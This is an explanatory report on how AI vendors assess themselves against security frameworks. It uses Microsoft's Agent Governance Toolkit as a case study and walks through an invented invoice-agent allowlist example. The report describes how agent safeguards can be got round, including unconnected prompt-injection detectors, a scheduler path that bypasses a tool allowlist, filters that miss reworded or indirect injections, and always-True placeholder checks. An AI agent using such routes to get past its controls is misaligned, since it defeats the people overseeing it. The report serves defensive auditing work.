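# Vendor self-assessment against AI security frameworks: what it shows, and when an independent audit is needed

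## What a vendor claims when it assesses itself

A vendor self-assessment is a company's own judgement of whether it or its product meets a published security framework. A framework is a list of risks, safeguards or management duties. AI software companies publish many such assessments, and most are mappings, which are tables that link each item in the framework to the part of the product that the vendor says addresses it. Buyers use these tables to decide which software to trust, and regulators and auditors sometimes use them as a starting point.

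Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released in April 2026, is a typical case. It is open-source software that checks what an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools as well as answering questions) is about to do, and can block the action. The announcement, Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), presents it as the "first toolkit to address all 10 OWASP agentic AI risks". OWASP is a non-profit body that publishes lists of the main security risks in various kinds of software. The toolkit's documentation makes a more limited claim. Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) maps the toolkit to a different OWASP list, which covers applications built around large language models (LLMs). A notice at the top calls the page "an internal self-assessment mapping, NOT a validated certification or third-party audit" and tells organisations to carry out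 their own assessments with qualified auditors. The index page, Microsoft's *Compliance*, labels every mapping in the project in much the same way, including those to American, European and international frameworks.

Other organizations publish similar notices. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Agent Trust Governance Alignment* states that its tables, which cover another toolkit, "do not constitute certification or formal compliance". The wording of these notices matters because "certification", "third-party" and "audit" have fixed meanings in the field, and Microsoft's notice is accurate on each of them.

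### Who assesses and who vouches

The definitions here come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that two international standards bodies maintain jointly. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something, such as a product, process, person, organisation or claim, fulfils specified requirements.

Assessments are classified by who performs them. Vendor self-assessment is the everyday name for first-party assessment, which is done by the organisation that provides what is being assessed, or that is itself being assessed. An assessment by a consultant is still first-party if the vendor controls the consultant. A second-party assessment is done by somebody with a user's interest, such as a purchaser, a consumer group or a government procurement office. A third-party assessment is done by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

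Attestation is a separate step from assessment. It is a statement, issued after a decision, that the requirements have been fulfilled. ISO/IEC call it a declaration when the provider issues it and a certification when a third party does, but have no special term for attestation by a second party. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, explains accreditation as a third party's formal statement that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do its job. A certifier's accreditation therefore does not show that any particular product meets the requirements. The chain ends in a self-declaration, because accreditation bodies themselves attest that they follow the standard for accreditation bodies, although peers from other bodies may also examine them.

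By these definitions, Microsoft's LLM page is a first-party assessment but hardly an attestation, because Microsoft concludes there that the toolkit fully mitigates none of the ten risks. The announcement comes closer to an attestation, but the OWASP list contains no requirements that a product could meet.

A vendor that does want to vouch formally for its product has a standard form for doing so, the supplier's declaration of conformity. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2004) sets out the minimum contents:

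- a unique identifier for the declaration
- the issuer's name and contact address
- the object, identified by name, type or model number
- the statement of conformity itself
- a complete list of the standards or other requirements concerned
- the date and place of issue
- the name, function and signature of an authorised person
- any limits on validity

The standard also recommends that the person who reviews the results not be the one who signs the declaration. The issuer must have procedures for re-evaluating the declaration when the product's design or the standard it is declared to meet changes, or when information turns up that the product may no longer conform. ISO/IEC deprecate the term "self-certification" because people confuse it with the work of certification bodies.

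Microsoft never presented its page as a formal declaration, so the page doesn't have to meet the declaration standard, but the comparison is still useful. The page gives a mapping version (1.0), a toolkit version (1.1.0) and a date (April 2026), but no signatory. Its title block refers to OWASP's 2025 list, while its ten main rows follow the 2023 categories, as Microsoft acknowledges in a note. In September 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new edition of the list, which leaves those rows two editions behind. Under the declaration standard, such a change should trigger a re-evaluation.

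Carnahan and Phelps say that people generally use a supplier's own declaration when at least one of three conditions holds: nonconformity would do little harm, suitable penalties exist for selling nonconforming products, or such products can be removed from the market. The low-harm condition looks doubtful for AI agents, since Microsoft itself describes agents as executing trades and managing infrastructure. Relying on declarations for agents therefore depends more on penalties and withdrawal, but open-source software is hard to withdraw once customers have copied it into their own systems.

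### Four kinds of framework

What a vendor means by "meets the framework" depends heavily on what the framework contains. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a performance standard for water pipes, which sets a pressure that the pipe must withstand and a test method, so a pipe either passes or fails. Most of the frameworks that AI vendors cite do not pair a measurable requirement with a test in this way.

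Each OWASP Top 10 lists ten ways a type of system can go wrong, such as prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The lists set no threshold for counting a risk as dealt with, so a vendor can claim at most that its product contains something relevant to each item. This is a weak claim, because a filter that recognises a few well-known English phrases counts as relevant to prompt injection, as does a far better filter. Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Top 10* marks all ten agent risks "Covered", using a looser rule of evidence than Microsoft applied to the LLM list.

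OWASP has objected to this use of its lists. In guidance on its 2021 list for web applications, it "discourages any claims of full coverage" and calls such claims untrue because no tool can comprehensively detect or prevent some of the risks, such as insecure design. It sends tool vendors instead to its Application Security Verification Standard, a list of testable requirements. The guidance predates the AI lists, but the reasoning seems to carry over. The 2023 LLM list included "Overreliance", people trusting a model's output too much, and it is hard to see how software could fully prevent that. OWASP now has an AI counterpart to the verification standard, whose requirements are each meant to be "verifiable, testable, and implementable". In *Assessment and Certification*, an early draft of a verification standard for language models, OWASP states that it certifies no vendors, verifiers or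 software, so a badge reading "OWASP certified" would not reflect any decision by OWASP.

Control catalogues are more specific than risk lists because they list safeguards (controls) rather than dangers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, publishes one called the AI Controls Matrix. According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), it grew from 243 control objectives in the first version to 247 in the July 2026 update, spread over 18 domains. The objectives cover areas from data-centre security and key management to the model itself, where 13 objectives deal with threats such as poisoning and unauthorised access. The catalogue comes with a questionnaire of 320 questions. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* reports that a company can answer the questions about itself (a first-party assessment) or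 use them to evaluate a supplier (a second-party assessment). The Alliance also runs a public registry that accepts both self-assessments and outside assessments, according to its *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*.

A vendor meets a control catalogue when it has put in place every control that applies to it. In Bregkou's procedure, an organisation identifies its AI systems, chooses the controls relevant to its role and those systems, implements them, and checks the result. Some selection is unavoidable, since a company that builds applications on somebody else's model can't protect that model's weights. But a vendor that reports meeting all applicable controls has itself decided which ones apply, so a reader needs to see the controls it left out.

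NIST's AI Risk Management Framework describes what an organisation should do about AI risk, under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), and leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the organisation. The Alliance compared its own catalogue of 247 controls with the NIST framework and a companion NIST document on generative AI. It found that 18 controls have a full counterpart in the NIST documents, 119 have a partial one and 110 have none. Bregkou attributes the gaps to design rather than neglect, because NIST leaves infrastructure security to other publications. A company meets a framework of this kind by having a working process for finding risks and deciding what to do about them, so two companies could both follow it faithfully and accept very different amounts of risk. A software product can supply logs and measurements to such a process, but it can't meet the framework by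 itself.

The last kind is the management-system standard, which for AI means ISO/IEC 42001. A management system is the way an organisation runs the connected parts of its business to reach its objectives. Carnahan and Phelps describe how certification works for such standards in general. The certifier compares the organisation's written policies and procedures with the standard, within a stated scope, and audits on a continuing basis whether the organisation has implemented them. Because this is real third-party attestation, buyers may read too much into it. The certificate covers the organisation's processes, not whether its products resist attacks, so a certified company could still ship an agent that falls to a simple prompt injection. Microsoft also maps its toolkit to ISO/IEC 42001. Since a software package has no management system, the mapping can only mean that the toolkit would help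 a customer who wants its own organisation certified.

### What a vendor's own statement can establish

A good self-attestation records who claimed what, on which date, about which version of the product and against which edition of the framework. Sales presentations are usually less specific, and without these details a later dispute over whether the claim was true can't begin.

A self-assessment can also make claims that others can check. For the safeguards it credits on the LLM page, Microsoft cites the file and usually the line numbers of the code. The code is public, so an engineer can check whether the safeguard exists and whether anything calls it. On its index page, Microsoft asks readers who find that the implementation doesn't match a claimed control to file a report citing the mapping page and the control's identifier. If the software were closed, only the vendor and anyone it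 gave access to the code could use such citations.

A vendor's admission that its product has a weakness is more credible than its assurance that a risk is covered, because the vendor knows its own code better than most outsiders do and has little to gain by inventing faults in it. When Microsoft reports that none of the ten LLM risks is fully mitigated, a reader can reasonably believe it without waiting for an auditor, but the same reasoning doesn't support a row marked "Covered".

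Finally, a statement can create liability, but only if a contract or statute gives it legal consequences. ISO/IEC note that the assurance in an attestation is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, attaches such consequences to the declaration it requires from manufacturers. Its Annex V, reproduced in Prighter's *EU Declaration of Conformity*, requires issuers to state that they make the declaration under their "sole responsibility". In the United States, a company that knowingly misstates its security to obtain government money can face a claim under the False Claims Act. A voluntary mapping with a disclaimer is a much weaker basis for liability, and vendors probably include the disclaimer partly for that reason.

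### What it cannot establish

A self-attestation can't show that the judgement behind it was unbiased. ISO/IEC distinguish impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome, from independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control. A vendor's engineers may well be impartial about their own product, but they aren't independent of it, and a reader can't tell from the finished document how impartial they were. The word "independent" can also mislead. On the LLM page, Microsoft describes its method as including "two independent code scans", followed by attempts to bypass each safeguard. This seems to mean that the scans were independent of each other, which is a sensible precaution against careless errors but doesn't address bias from Microsoft's own interest in the result.

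It also can't show that the evidence is complete. Line citations let a reader verify what the vendor found and chose to report, but they don't reveal weaknesses nobody looked for, attacks nobody tried or components outside the scope. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers only the electrical safety of the cord can't give confidence in the pot, because it doesn't cover the heating element. Scope is often unclear even in careful documents. Microsoft reports scanning "all 4 packages" of the toolkit, but the announcement from the same month counts seven. The difference may only reflect how the project groups its code, but a customer who relies on one of the seven would want to know whether the scan covered it.

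The remaining gap is between the product the vendor assessed and the system the customer runs. According to the announcement, customers can install each of the toolkit's packages separately and start with just one. The prompt-injection detector is opt-in, and some protections work with one agent framework but not with others. Two companies could therefore both run version 1.1.0 with quite different safeguards switched on. An independent auditor that certified the toolkit in a laboratory configuration would know no more than Microsoft does about how a particular bank had set it up. Somebody would have to examine the bank's own deployment to find out.

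## How a control is matched to code and tests

Each row in a mapping lists the vendor's conclusion about one framework item and sometimes the file it is based on. To check that conclusion, a reader has to redo the vendor's work by deciding what the item requires, finding the code meant to meet it, and testing whether that code stops anything in a running system.

NIST sets out a method for this in SP 800-53A, which gives an assessment procedure for each control in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. NIST (2022) issued the current revision of SP 800-53A in January 2022 and patched it in November 2023. In August 2025 NIST updated both documents, adding three controls and their procedures. A vendor can use the method on its own product, since NIST (2021) offered the procedures for both self-assessments and third-party assessments.

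The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assessing security requirements for specified information (ITSP.10.171-01)* (2026) shows the method clearly. It adapts SP 800-171A, a related NIST publication that covers outside organisations holding sensitive government information. The Centre reports no substantial technical changes, so its wording is a good guide to NIST's.

### Statements, methods and findings

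The method starts by splitting each requirement into determination statements, each a single claim about the system that an assessor can judge true or false. For example, the Canadian procedure splits the requirement that a system run only authorised software into three statements: the organisation has identified the authorised programs, the system blocks all others, and the organisation reviews and updates the list at a set interval. The organisation has to choose the interval before the assessment, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the reviews are frequent enough.

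FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, has also been rewriting its rules to be more direct. FedRAMP (2026) compares the old rules to paragraphs about "the theory of paint" and the new ones to a plain instruction to paint the exterior.

The assessor then judges each statement by examining, interviewing or testing. Examining means reading or observing something, such as a policy, a settings file or the code. Interviewing means questioning the people who run the system. Testing means operating the safeguard under known conditions and comparing what happens with what should happen. For authorised software, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests examining the list of authorised software and the system settings, interviewing administrators, and testing the mechanism that enforces the list. The assessor selects from these suggestions, so two assessments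 of the same requirement can rest on very different evidence, and readers can't see the difference if a report gives only the result.

Each method also has a depth (how closely the assessor looks) and a coverage (how much the assessor looks at). The Canadian text calls coverage "scope". NIST grades both as basic, focused or comprehensive. Basic coverage means a representative sample. A test of basic depth assumes no knowledge of how the safeguard works inside, while a comprehensive one draws on detailed knowledge of it.

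The Canadian Centre explains coverage with the example of a fence around three-quarters of a site. An assessor who asks only whether there is a fence will correctly be told yes, but an intruder can still enter through the unfenced quarter. Software has the same problem when a check guards only some of the routes to a dangerous action.

The assessor records each result as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". "Satisfied" means that the system fully meets the objective. "Other than satisfied" covers possible faults and cases where the assessor couldn't get enough information to decide. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever claims that the control works. A vendor reverses this burden if it marks an item as covered until somebody finds a gap.

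### An invented example: approved tools

In this invented example, a company sells an agent that handles suppliers' invoices and wants to claim that "the agent may call only approved tools". A tool here is software that the product can run when the model requests it. One customer has approved three: `find_supplier`, `read_invoice` and `draft_payment`. The product also contains `send_payment`, which the customer wants only its human staff to use.

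The vendor first limits the assessment to the standard installation of version 3.2, leaving out add-ons that customers write themselves. It includes the overnight job scheduler because most customers use it, although excluding it would make the assessment easier.

Next, the vendor breaks the requirement into statements:

- The approved tools are on a list that gives each tool's name and version.
- The agent can't run a tool that is missing from the list, by any route.
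- The restriction is on in the settings that the vendor ships.
- If the product can't read the list, the agent runs no tools at all.
- Only named administrators can change the list.
- The administrators review the list every quarter.

NIST's guidance on authorised software, which myctrl.tools' *CM-7(5) Authorized Software* reproduces, allows an organisation to approve only specific versions of a program and to break programs down into finer parts. Both are useful for agents. A tool that runs any command the model sends it is a single entry on the list of approved software, but approving it amounts to approving nearly every program on the machine.

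The vendor's engineers then look for the code, and find this:

```
def call_tool(name, arguments):
    if settings.enforce_list and name not in APPROVED:
        log_refusal(name)
        raise ToolRefused(name)
    return TOOLS[name](arguments)
```

To trace the enforcement path, an engineer follows a real request through the product. The model writes out a request for a tool, the product extracts the tool's name and passes it to `call_tool`, and `call_tool` compares the name with the list before running anything. This shows that the check can block a call, but there may still be a way round it. The engineer therefore also works backwards from every line of code that runs a tool, and this search turns up the scheduler:

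```
def run_overnight_job(job):
    for step in job.steps:
        TOOLS[step.name](step.arguments)
```

The agent can create overnight jobs. It can put `send_payment` into one, and the product will run it without consulting the list.

Counting the routes by which the agent can run a tool makes this kind of gap harder to overlook. *Allowlist Authorized Software*, a specification for assessing the controls of the Center for Internet Security, has the assessor first count the machines that can enforce a software allowlist, which gives the number the safeguard should cover. Here, the agent has two routes, and the check covers one of them.

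Another fault is that `enforce_list` is off by default. The vendor added the check in version 3.0 and left it off so that the upgrade wouldn't break existing customers' agents. A customer who installs the product and keeps the default settings has no restriction.

The vendor fixes both faults, releases version 3.3 and tests it. Some tests check that permitted requests still work. For example, a request for `read_invoice` should return the invoice. Without these tests, an agent that refused every request would pass. Other tests check that the agent refuses a request for `send_payment`, a request for a tool that doesn't exist, an overnight job containing `send_payment`, and a request for any tool while the list file is missing. For each refusal, the tester checks the payment system's own records as well as the error message, because a faulty product could report a refusal after sending the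 money.

Something other than the check can also stop a test payment. If the tester asks the agent in ordinary language to send a payment, the model may refuse before `call_tool` runs. A differently worded request might get past the model, and then only code that the test never reached could stop the payment. The tester should therefore also feed tool requests directly into the product, as if the model had generated them. `send_payment` may also fail because the test machine has no connection to a payment system. To rule this out, the tester can connect a dummy payment system, switch the check off and confirm that the payment goes through.

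The 2014 edition of NIST's SP 800-53A, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, does not cover detailed test scripts for particular software, which NIST leaves to the assessor. Two vendors could therefore follow the same procedure and write tests of very different quality.

All of this evidence comes from the vendor's own installation, so somebody also has to collect evidence from the customer's. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) distinguishes between a safeguard that is in place and one that works. If a cloud provider's documents describe firewall rules that block traffic, the provider must show that the rules are in place and, separately, that the firewall is blocking traffic. For the invoice agent, an administrator would read the list and the settings from the running system, confirm the version, and look at the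 log of refusals. An empty log could mean either that the agent has never asked for a forbidden tool or that the check is off. The customer can find out by adding a harmless unapproved tool that only records when it runs, and requesting it once a day. Interviews also help, since an administrator may mention that support staff switch the check off when it gets in the way, which nobody could learn from the code.

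Finally, the vendor records a result for each statement, with the evidence, the version, the settings, the assessor's name and the date. The vendor can't mark the quarterly review as satisfied, because only the customer has the evidence for it.

### Five levels of evidence

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security distinguishes the strength of a safeguard from its assurance, which is the basis for confidence that it works as intended. A strong login design whose implementation has not been reviewed or tested protects less effectively than a similar design that has been tested thoroughly. The approved-tools claim can likewise have very different amounts of assurance behind the same wording.

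| Level of evidence | What the vendor can produce | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A document makes the claim | A security page stating that the agent calls only approved tools | Nobody ever wrote the check |
| 2. The code exists | The file and line of `call_tool` | The shipped settings leave the check off, or overnight jobs go round it |
| 3. The product calls the code by default | A trace of every route to a tool, plus the shipped settings | The check gives the wrong answer: it accepts any name that begins with an approved name |
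| 4. Tests show refusals | Tests that should succeed and tests that should end in refusal, with results | An approved tool can do the forbidden thing: `read_invoice` opens any web address, including the one that releases payments |
| 5. An independent tester fails to get past the check | A report of the tester's access, time and attempts | An attack the tester didn't think of, or a fault that arrives with the next version |

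A file-and-line citation can look like stronger evidence than it is, because it is precise, easy to verify, and leads to real code that does roughly what the vendor described. A citation of `call_tool` in version 3.2 would have been accurate even though the product, as shipped, restricted nothing.

The `read_invoice` fault is different because the check works as designed and the tests report it correctly. The vendor made the mistake when it wrote the statements, which restrict the names of tools, whereas the customer cares about payments. The vendor's own engineers are likely to miss this because they wrote the tests from the same statements. An outsider who starts from what a thief would want has a better chance of finding it.

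An independent test doesn't replace tracing a control to its code. If a tester with no access to the code fails to get a prohibited response, the model may have declined every request itself while the check was switched off. The tester's failure is much stronger evidence that the check works if someone has also shown that it was running.

FedRAMP requires its assessors to examine the safeguards themselves, not just documents, and to confirm that the safeguards have the intended effect. This includes looking at the code where appropriate. A vendor can produce the first four levels of evidence without outside help, but the independent attempt needs someone from outside. If the code is open, a customer can repeat the vendor's work on those four levels.

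### Traceability tables and machine-readable records

A traceability table links each requirement to its statements, the code, the tests and the latest results. Reading from the requirement to the test shows which claims lack evidence, and reading from the test back to the requirement shows which claims would lose evidence if an engineer deleted the test. Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) — Alignment Assessment* (2026) is a partial example. It lists the files and classes behind each item and requires production-ready code with tests and documentation for the rating "Fully Addressed", but most of its rows don't identify the tests.

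Such tables tend to go out of date as the code changes if people maintain them by hand. OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, is a set of formats that NIST developed for writing control catalogues, security plans and assessment results as structured data. If the invoice vendor kept its record in OSCAL, a program could list every statement whose evidence predates the current release. NIST already publishes SP 800-53 in OSCAL, as well as in JSON (a general-purpose data format) and spreadsheets. Automating the assessments themselves is an older idea. In 2017 NIST described how to split controls into determination statements so that software could assess most of the catalogue.

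FedRAMP built its 20x certification path around automated evidence. Its older path, Rev5, relies heavily on written descriptions. Under 20x, providers keep validating a set of short statements called Key Security Indicators, such as "Logs are persistently reviewed and audited". For each indicator in the pilot, providers recorded the current status, the resources they would validate, the automated and manual checks they would run, and how often they would run them, according to FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators*. In May 2026, FedRAMP cut the indicators from 60 to 46 and reworded most of them as outcomes, according to its *Changelog* (2026), although more than 150 other rules apply.

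The second pilot phase of FedRAMP 20x ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions (FedRAMP, 2026). On 25 June, FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) declared 20x widely available, with applications opening in August for Class A (pilot use) and Classes B and C (low and moderate impact). Class D, for high-impact systems, had not yet been piloted. The new rules apply to everyone from 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027.

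Every 20x package includes machine-readable data, according to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026). FedRAMP sets the general requirements but leaves the structure to industry, and it named the OSCAL Foundation as one partner that can supply templates. In June FedRAMP published JSON schemas for the packages. The 500 or more services on the older path will move more slowly. Most commenters on the original proposal were deeply concerned about its complexity. In response, FedRAMP planned in March to require comprehensive machine-readable data only from Class D services, starting in November 2027, and to accept mostly semi-structured text from the rest.

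Automated checks find some faults quickly, but running them more often doesn't widen what they cover. An hourly check that `enforce_list` is on could soon catch an administrator who had switched it off. But the same check would have kept passing while overnight jobs bypassed the list, because nobody had written a check for that route.

The wording of an indicator can also leave much to judgement. One FedRAMP indicator reads, "The functionality and privileges for infrastructure and services are strictly defined." A provider could arguably meet that with a carefully written list of tools, even if no code enforces it. This is perhaps part of the reason FedRAMP has kept outside assessors. Providers in Classes B, C and D must have an independent assessment every year, and under 20x it must cover every indicator. The yearly assessment is optional for Class A.

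### Where mappings go wrong

Vendors are probably most often tempted to count a partly met requirement as met. Under NIST's rule, a requirement with six statements is satisfied only if all six are true. A vendor that satisfies five might mark the requirement as covered or report 83%, but neither result shows which statement failed. If it was the "by any route" statement, the other five may provide very little protection, since an attacker will use the open route.

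Dividing the framework into units that are too coarse has a similar effect. The Canadian procedure for account management contains more than twenty determination statements, ranging from which types of account the organisation allows to how soon the system disables an idle one. A vendor could write a single row, "Account management: met", and cite a file that creates accounts. The file would support one or two of the statements, but the row would seem to cover all of them. A reader can spot this by comparing the number of rows with the number of separate requirements in the framework.

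Some vendors cite a policy as proof of a technical control. A policy that forbids unapproved tools is good evidence that the company has decided to forbid them, but it doesn't show that the software blocks calls to them. Some also make the reverse mistake of citing code as proof that people follow a procedure. Code in the invoice agent can't prove that administrators review the list every quarter. Verifying the reviews requires dated records and probably a conversation with the people who did them.

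Crosswalks, which are tables that link the items of one framework to related items in another, can save a company from assessing the same safeguard twice, but they cause subtler errors. A link usually means that two items overlap, but readers can easily take it to mean that they are equivalent. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists related SP 800-53 controls under each indicator. Under an indicator about automatically generating real-time inventories, it lists CM-7(5), the control on authorised software. An inventory helps an organisation decide which programs to authorise, but it doesn't block the others. A provider that reused its inventory result for CM-7(5) would be claiming to block unauthorised software when it might not. The Cloud Security Alliance's comparison of its own catalogue with NIST's showed that full equivalents can be rare.

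A company can safely reuse evidence across assessments if it judges each one separately. The invoice vendor's refusal tests might be relevant to an OWASP item, a NIST control and a customer's questionnaire. For each, somebody still has to write out the statements that need evidence, check which ones the tests address, and find new evidence for the rest.

FedRAMP permits some reuse of assessments where a mistake would do less harm. In January 2026, it proposed letting agencies rely on existing outside assessments under other frameworks to try out cloud services quickly for low-risk purposes (FedRAMP, 2026). Under the final rules, 20x Class A providers must meet the expectations of the alternative framework they used, while Classes B, C and D must use FedRAMP's own indicators.

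A correct mapping can go out of date when the framework changes, even if the product doesn't. On 13 October 2026, less than four months after launching its new rules, FedRAMP revised the related controls for most of its indicators. The indicator on least privilege (giving each user or device access only to what it needs) gained 18 related controls, though its wording didn't change. A crosswalk copied in September would have been out of date by November. FedRAMP's May preview had also removed the separate indicator for phishing-resistant login and moved its content into another, so an older table that includes it now cites an identifier that no longer exists.

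A record therefore needs to include the product version, the settings, and the editions of the framework and any crosswalk, and a change to any of these is a reason to check again. For this purpose, the Canadian procedures include a statement that the system still satisfies its security requirements after a change. The invoice vendor can run its refusal tests automatically on every release, which would catch a change that broke the check. But if version 3.4 adds a third way to run a tool, the old tests will all pass, and an engineer will have to repeat the backwards search to find it.

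## One toolkit, four self-assessments: a case study

Microsoft has mapped its Agent Governance Toolkit to more than half a dozen frameworks, and four of the results are hard to reconcile. The frameworks differ, but Microsoft assessed largely the same code each time, so a good part of the disagreement probably comes from how Microsoft did the assessments.

Developers usually build agents on a framework such as LangChain or CrewAI, and the toolkit plugs into each framework through an adapter. The adapter passes each tool request to a policy engine, which checks the request against the customer's rules. In the launch announcement, Microsoft also lists cryptographic identities for agents, privilege levels called execution rings, circuit breakers that isolate a failing agent before others fail with it, and a kill switch for emergencies.

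One of the four frameworks, the Agentic Trust Framework (ATF), is new and little known. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) presents it as an open specification with 25 core requirements, five in each of five areas: identity, behaviour, data governance, segmentation (limits on what an agent can reach) and incident response. ATF also defines four levels of autonomy, named after job titles. An Intern agent can only read and report, a Junior acts after a human approves, a Senior acts and then notifies people, and a Principal runs its own domain.

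Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) lists all 25 requirements as "addressed" by the toolkit. Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2026) lists 12 of 19 items as fully addressed and seven as partially addressed, with no gaps. Microsoft marks all ten risks in OWASP's Agentic Top 10 as "Covered". On OWASP's list of LLM risks, Microsoft found none fully mitigated, nine partially covered and one, model theft, out of scope because the toolkit doesn't host models.

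### Two standards of proof

In its LLM mapping, Microsoft explains much of the difference. For that mapping, its engineers had to cite the code for each safeguard and try to bypass the safeguard. For the agentic mapping, Microsoft had required only "capability presence", meaning the toolkit contains something relevant to the risk. Microsoft expects that the same bypass tests would probably reveal similar gaps in the agentic mapping.

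The row on supply-chain risks shows that the presence of a component can be weak evidence that a risk is covered. Microsoft marks the risk "Covered" based on an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the models, datasets and software that an agent depends on. The component it cites is a specification, a text file describing what such an inventory should contain. Code that produces the inventory may well exist, but the row doesn't cite any.

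The toolkit's `agt verify` command also automates this weaker standard. The release notes tell users to run it to "confirm OWASP ASI 2026 compliance" (ASI is OWASP's abbreviation for its work on agents). In basic mode, according to a Microsoft tutorial, the command marks a control as present if the software module behind it loads. A module that loads but approves everything would therefore pass.

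Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)*, a second mapping to the agentic list, traces two incidents to placeholder functions in the trust checks that always returned "True". The project now has a tool that flags such placeholders as critical. The Microsoft README also describes an option for `agt verify` to examine evidence from a running system, with a strict mode that fails weak evidence. This is a much better test, but only for customers who collect the evidence.

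### Detection without enforcement

According to Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract*, every adapter extends the base class `BaseIntegration`, which runs `pre_execute()` before the agent acts and `post_execute()` afterwards. On this path, a detector can stop an action only if the code around that action calls the detector and enforces its verdict. In the LLM mapping, Microsoft reports that six of the ten risks have detectors that are not connected in this way.

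The connection can fail at several points. `PromptInjectionDetector` scans text for signs of an attack, but no adapter's `pre_execute()` calls it. `TokenBudgetTracker` counts the text an agent has used and raises a flag when the agent exceeds its budget, but nothing checks the flag. `ScopeGuard` can return a "hard fail" when an agent changes too many files, and no production code reads that result. After each action, `post_execute()` measures how far the output has drifted from a baseline and records an event if the drift is large, but it lets the output through whatever the score.

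A fault in the confidence check is harder to spot. By default, `pre_execute()` should stop any action in which the agent's confidence is below 0.8. The check runs at the right point, but no adapter supplies a confidence value, so there is nothing to compare with the threshold. An engineer who traced the enforcement path and confirmed the default settings could easily have marked this control as passed. Only sending a low-confidence action through a real adapter would have exposed the fault.

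Microsoft doesn't say which six risks it means. Its count may be low, because the detailed entries describe a disconnected or purely advisory detector for eight of the ten risks.

Other safeguards in the toolkit do block an agent's actions. The toolkit refuses tools that aren't on the customer's list and stops a session after a set number of tool calls, ten by default. It also has a gateway for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The gateway runs five checks on each call, refuses the call if a check crashes, and can require a person's approval for sensitive tools. A customer who mainly wants to restrict which tools an agent can use would get real protection from these safeguards, even though Microsoft rates the corresponding risks only "Partial".

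There is also a case for leaving detectors disconnected. Microsoft says the separation is intentional, so that an agent's operators can decide what to block. A crude pattern-matcher will sometimes flag harmless text, and a bank may prefer an alert to a halted payment. But the operators then have to write the connecting code, and Microsoft concludes that the toolkit should supply it as an option. Microsoft also wrote in its launch announcement that "Optional security tends to go unadopted," which is the best argument against the present arrangement.

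### Three controls, four verdicts

Three controls appear in enough of the documents to compare.

| Control | OWASP Agentic Top 10 | ATF | NIST AI RMF | OWASP LLM Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | Covered: ends agents that show rogue behaviour | Fully met: a kill function, six possible reasons and a typed command | Fully addressed, as part of risk response | Partial: only the typed command triggers it |
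| Injection prevention | Covered: the policy engine blocks unauthorised actions | Fully met: a detector with 12 or more patterns, plus other scanners | Fully addressed: the detector counts as evidence that risks are identified | Partial: no adapter calls the detector, and its patterns miss paraphrases and other languages |
| Output validation | No row of its own | Fully met: a quality evaluator and three other components | Partially addressed: the same evaluator, as part of evaluation | Partial: the check after each action never blocks, and nothing filters prose |

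The wording of the frameworks explains most of the difference on the kill switch. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for a manual way to terminate an agent in under a second. An operator's typed command is manual, so "fully met" is a reasonable verdict on that part of the requirement. But Microsoft cites no measurement of termination time, although the time limit is the easiest part of the requirement to test.

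The same switch looks weaker as a way to contain rogue agents. In the launch announcement, Microsoft calls it an "automated kill switch". The code includes behavioural drift and exceeded rate limits among the reasons for termination, which suggests that those events trigger the switch. Microsoft found that in version 1.1.0 only the handler for the typed command used it. The adapter for Microsoft's own agent framework could stop a suspected rogue agent by another mechanism, but the other adapters could not.

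ATF's wording helps Microsoft less with injection. The requirement is titled "Injection Prevention", but its description requires only detection of prompt injection and adversarial inputs, so on a generous reading, a detector that never blocks could satisfy it. But a detector that no adapter calls detects nothing in a running agent unless the customer connects it.

Some attacks would escape even a connected detector. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* says the toolkit doesn't detect indirect prompt injection, where the instructions arrive in something like a web page or an email. Microsoft's *OWASP MCP Top 10*, a mapping to OWASP's list of MCP risks, describes a scanner that checks tool outputs for such instructions, but still rates the risk of subverted intent "Partial" because encoded or reworded attacks can get past pattern-matching. The "fully met" rating under ATF seems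 inconsistent with that weakness.

The verdict on output validation has the weakest support. Under ATF, outputs must conform to an expected structure and to content policies, so something has to reject those that don't. Microsoft cites a content quality scorer, a quality assessor, a policy template and the drift detector. In the NIST mapping, however, Microsoft describes the quality assessor as a tool for plugins, which is different from checking what an agent writes. The template does nothing until a customer loads it, and in version 1.1.0 the drift detector couldn't stop an output. Any of the four might help to build an output check, but Microsoft cites no test in this entry in which the toolkit rejects a bad output.

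### Checking the sums and the units

A reader can find other problems without reading the code. At the top of the ATF assessment, Microsoft reports 18 requirements fully met and seven partially met, but the individual entries and the subtotals for the five headings both add up to 19 and six. The summary of gaps also has seven rows, but the seventh is about the toolkit's .NET package and has no requirement number.

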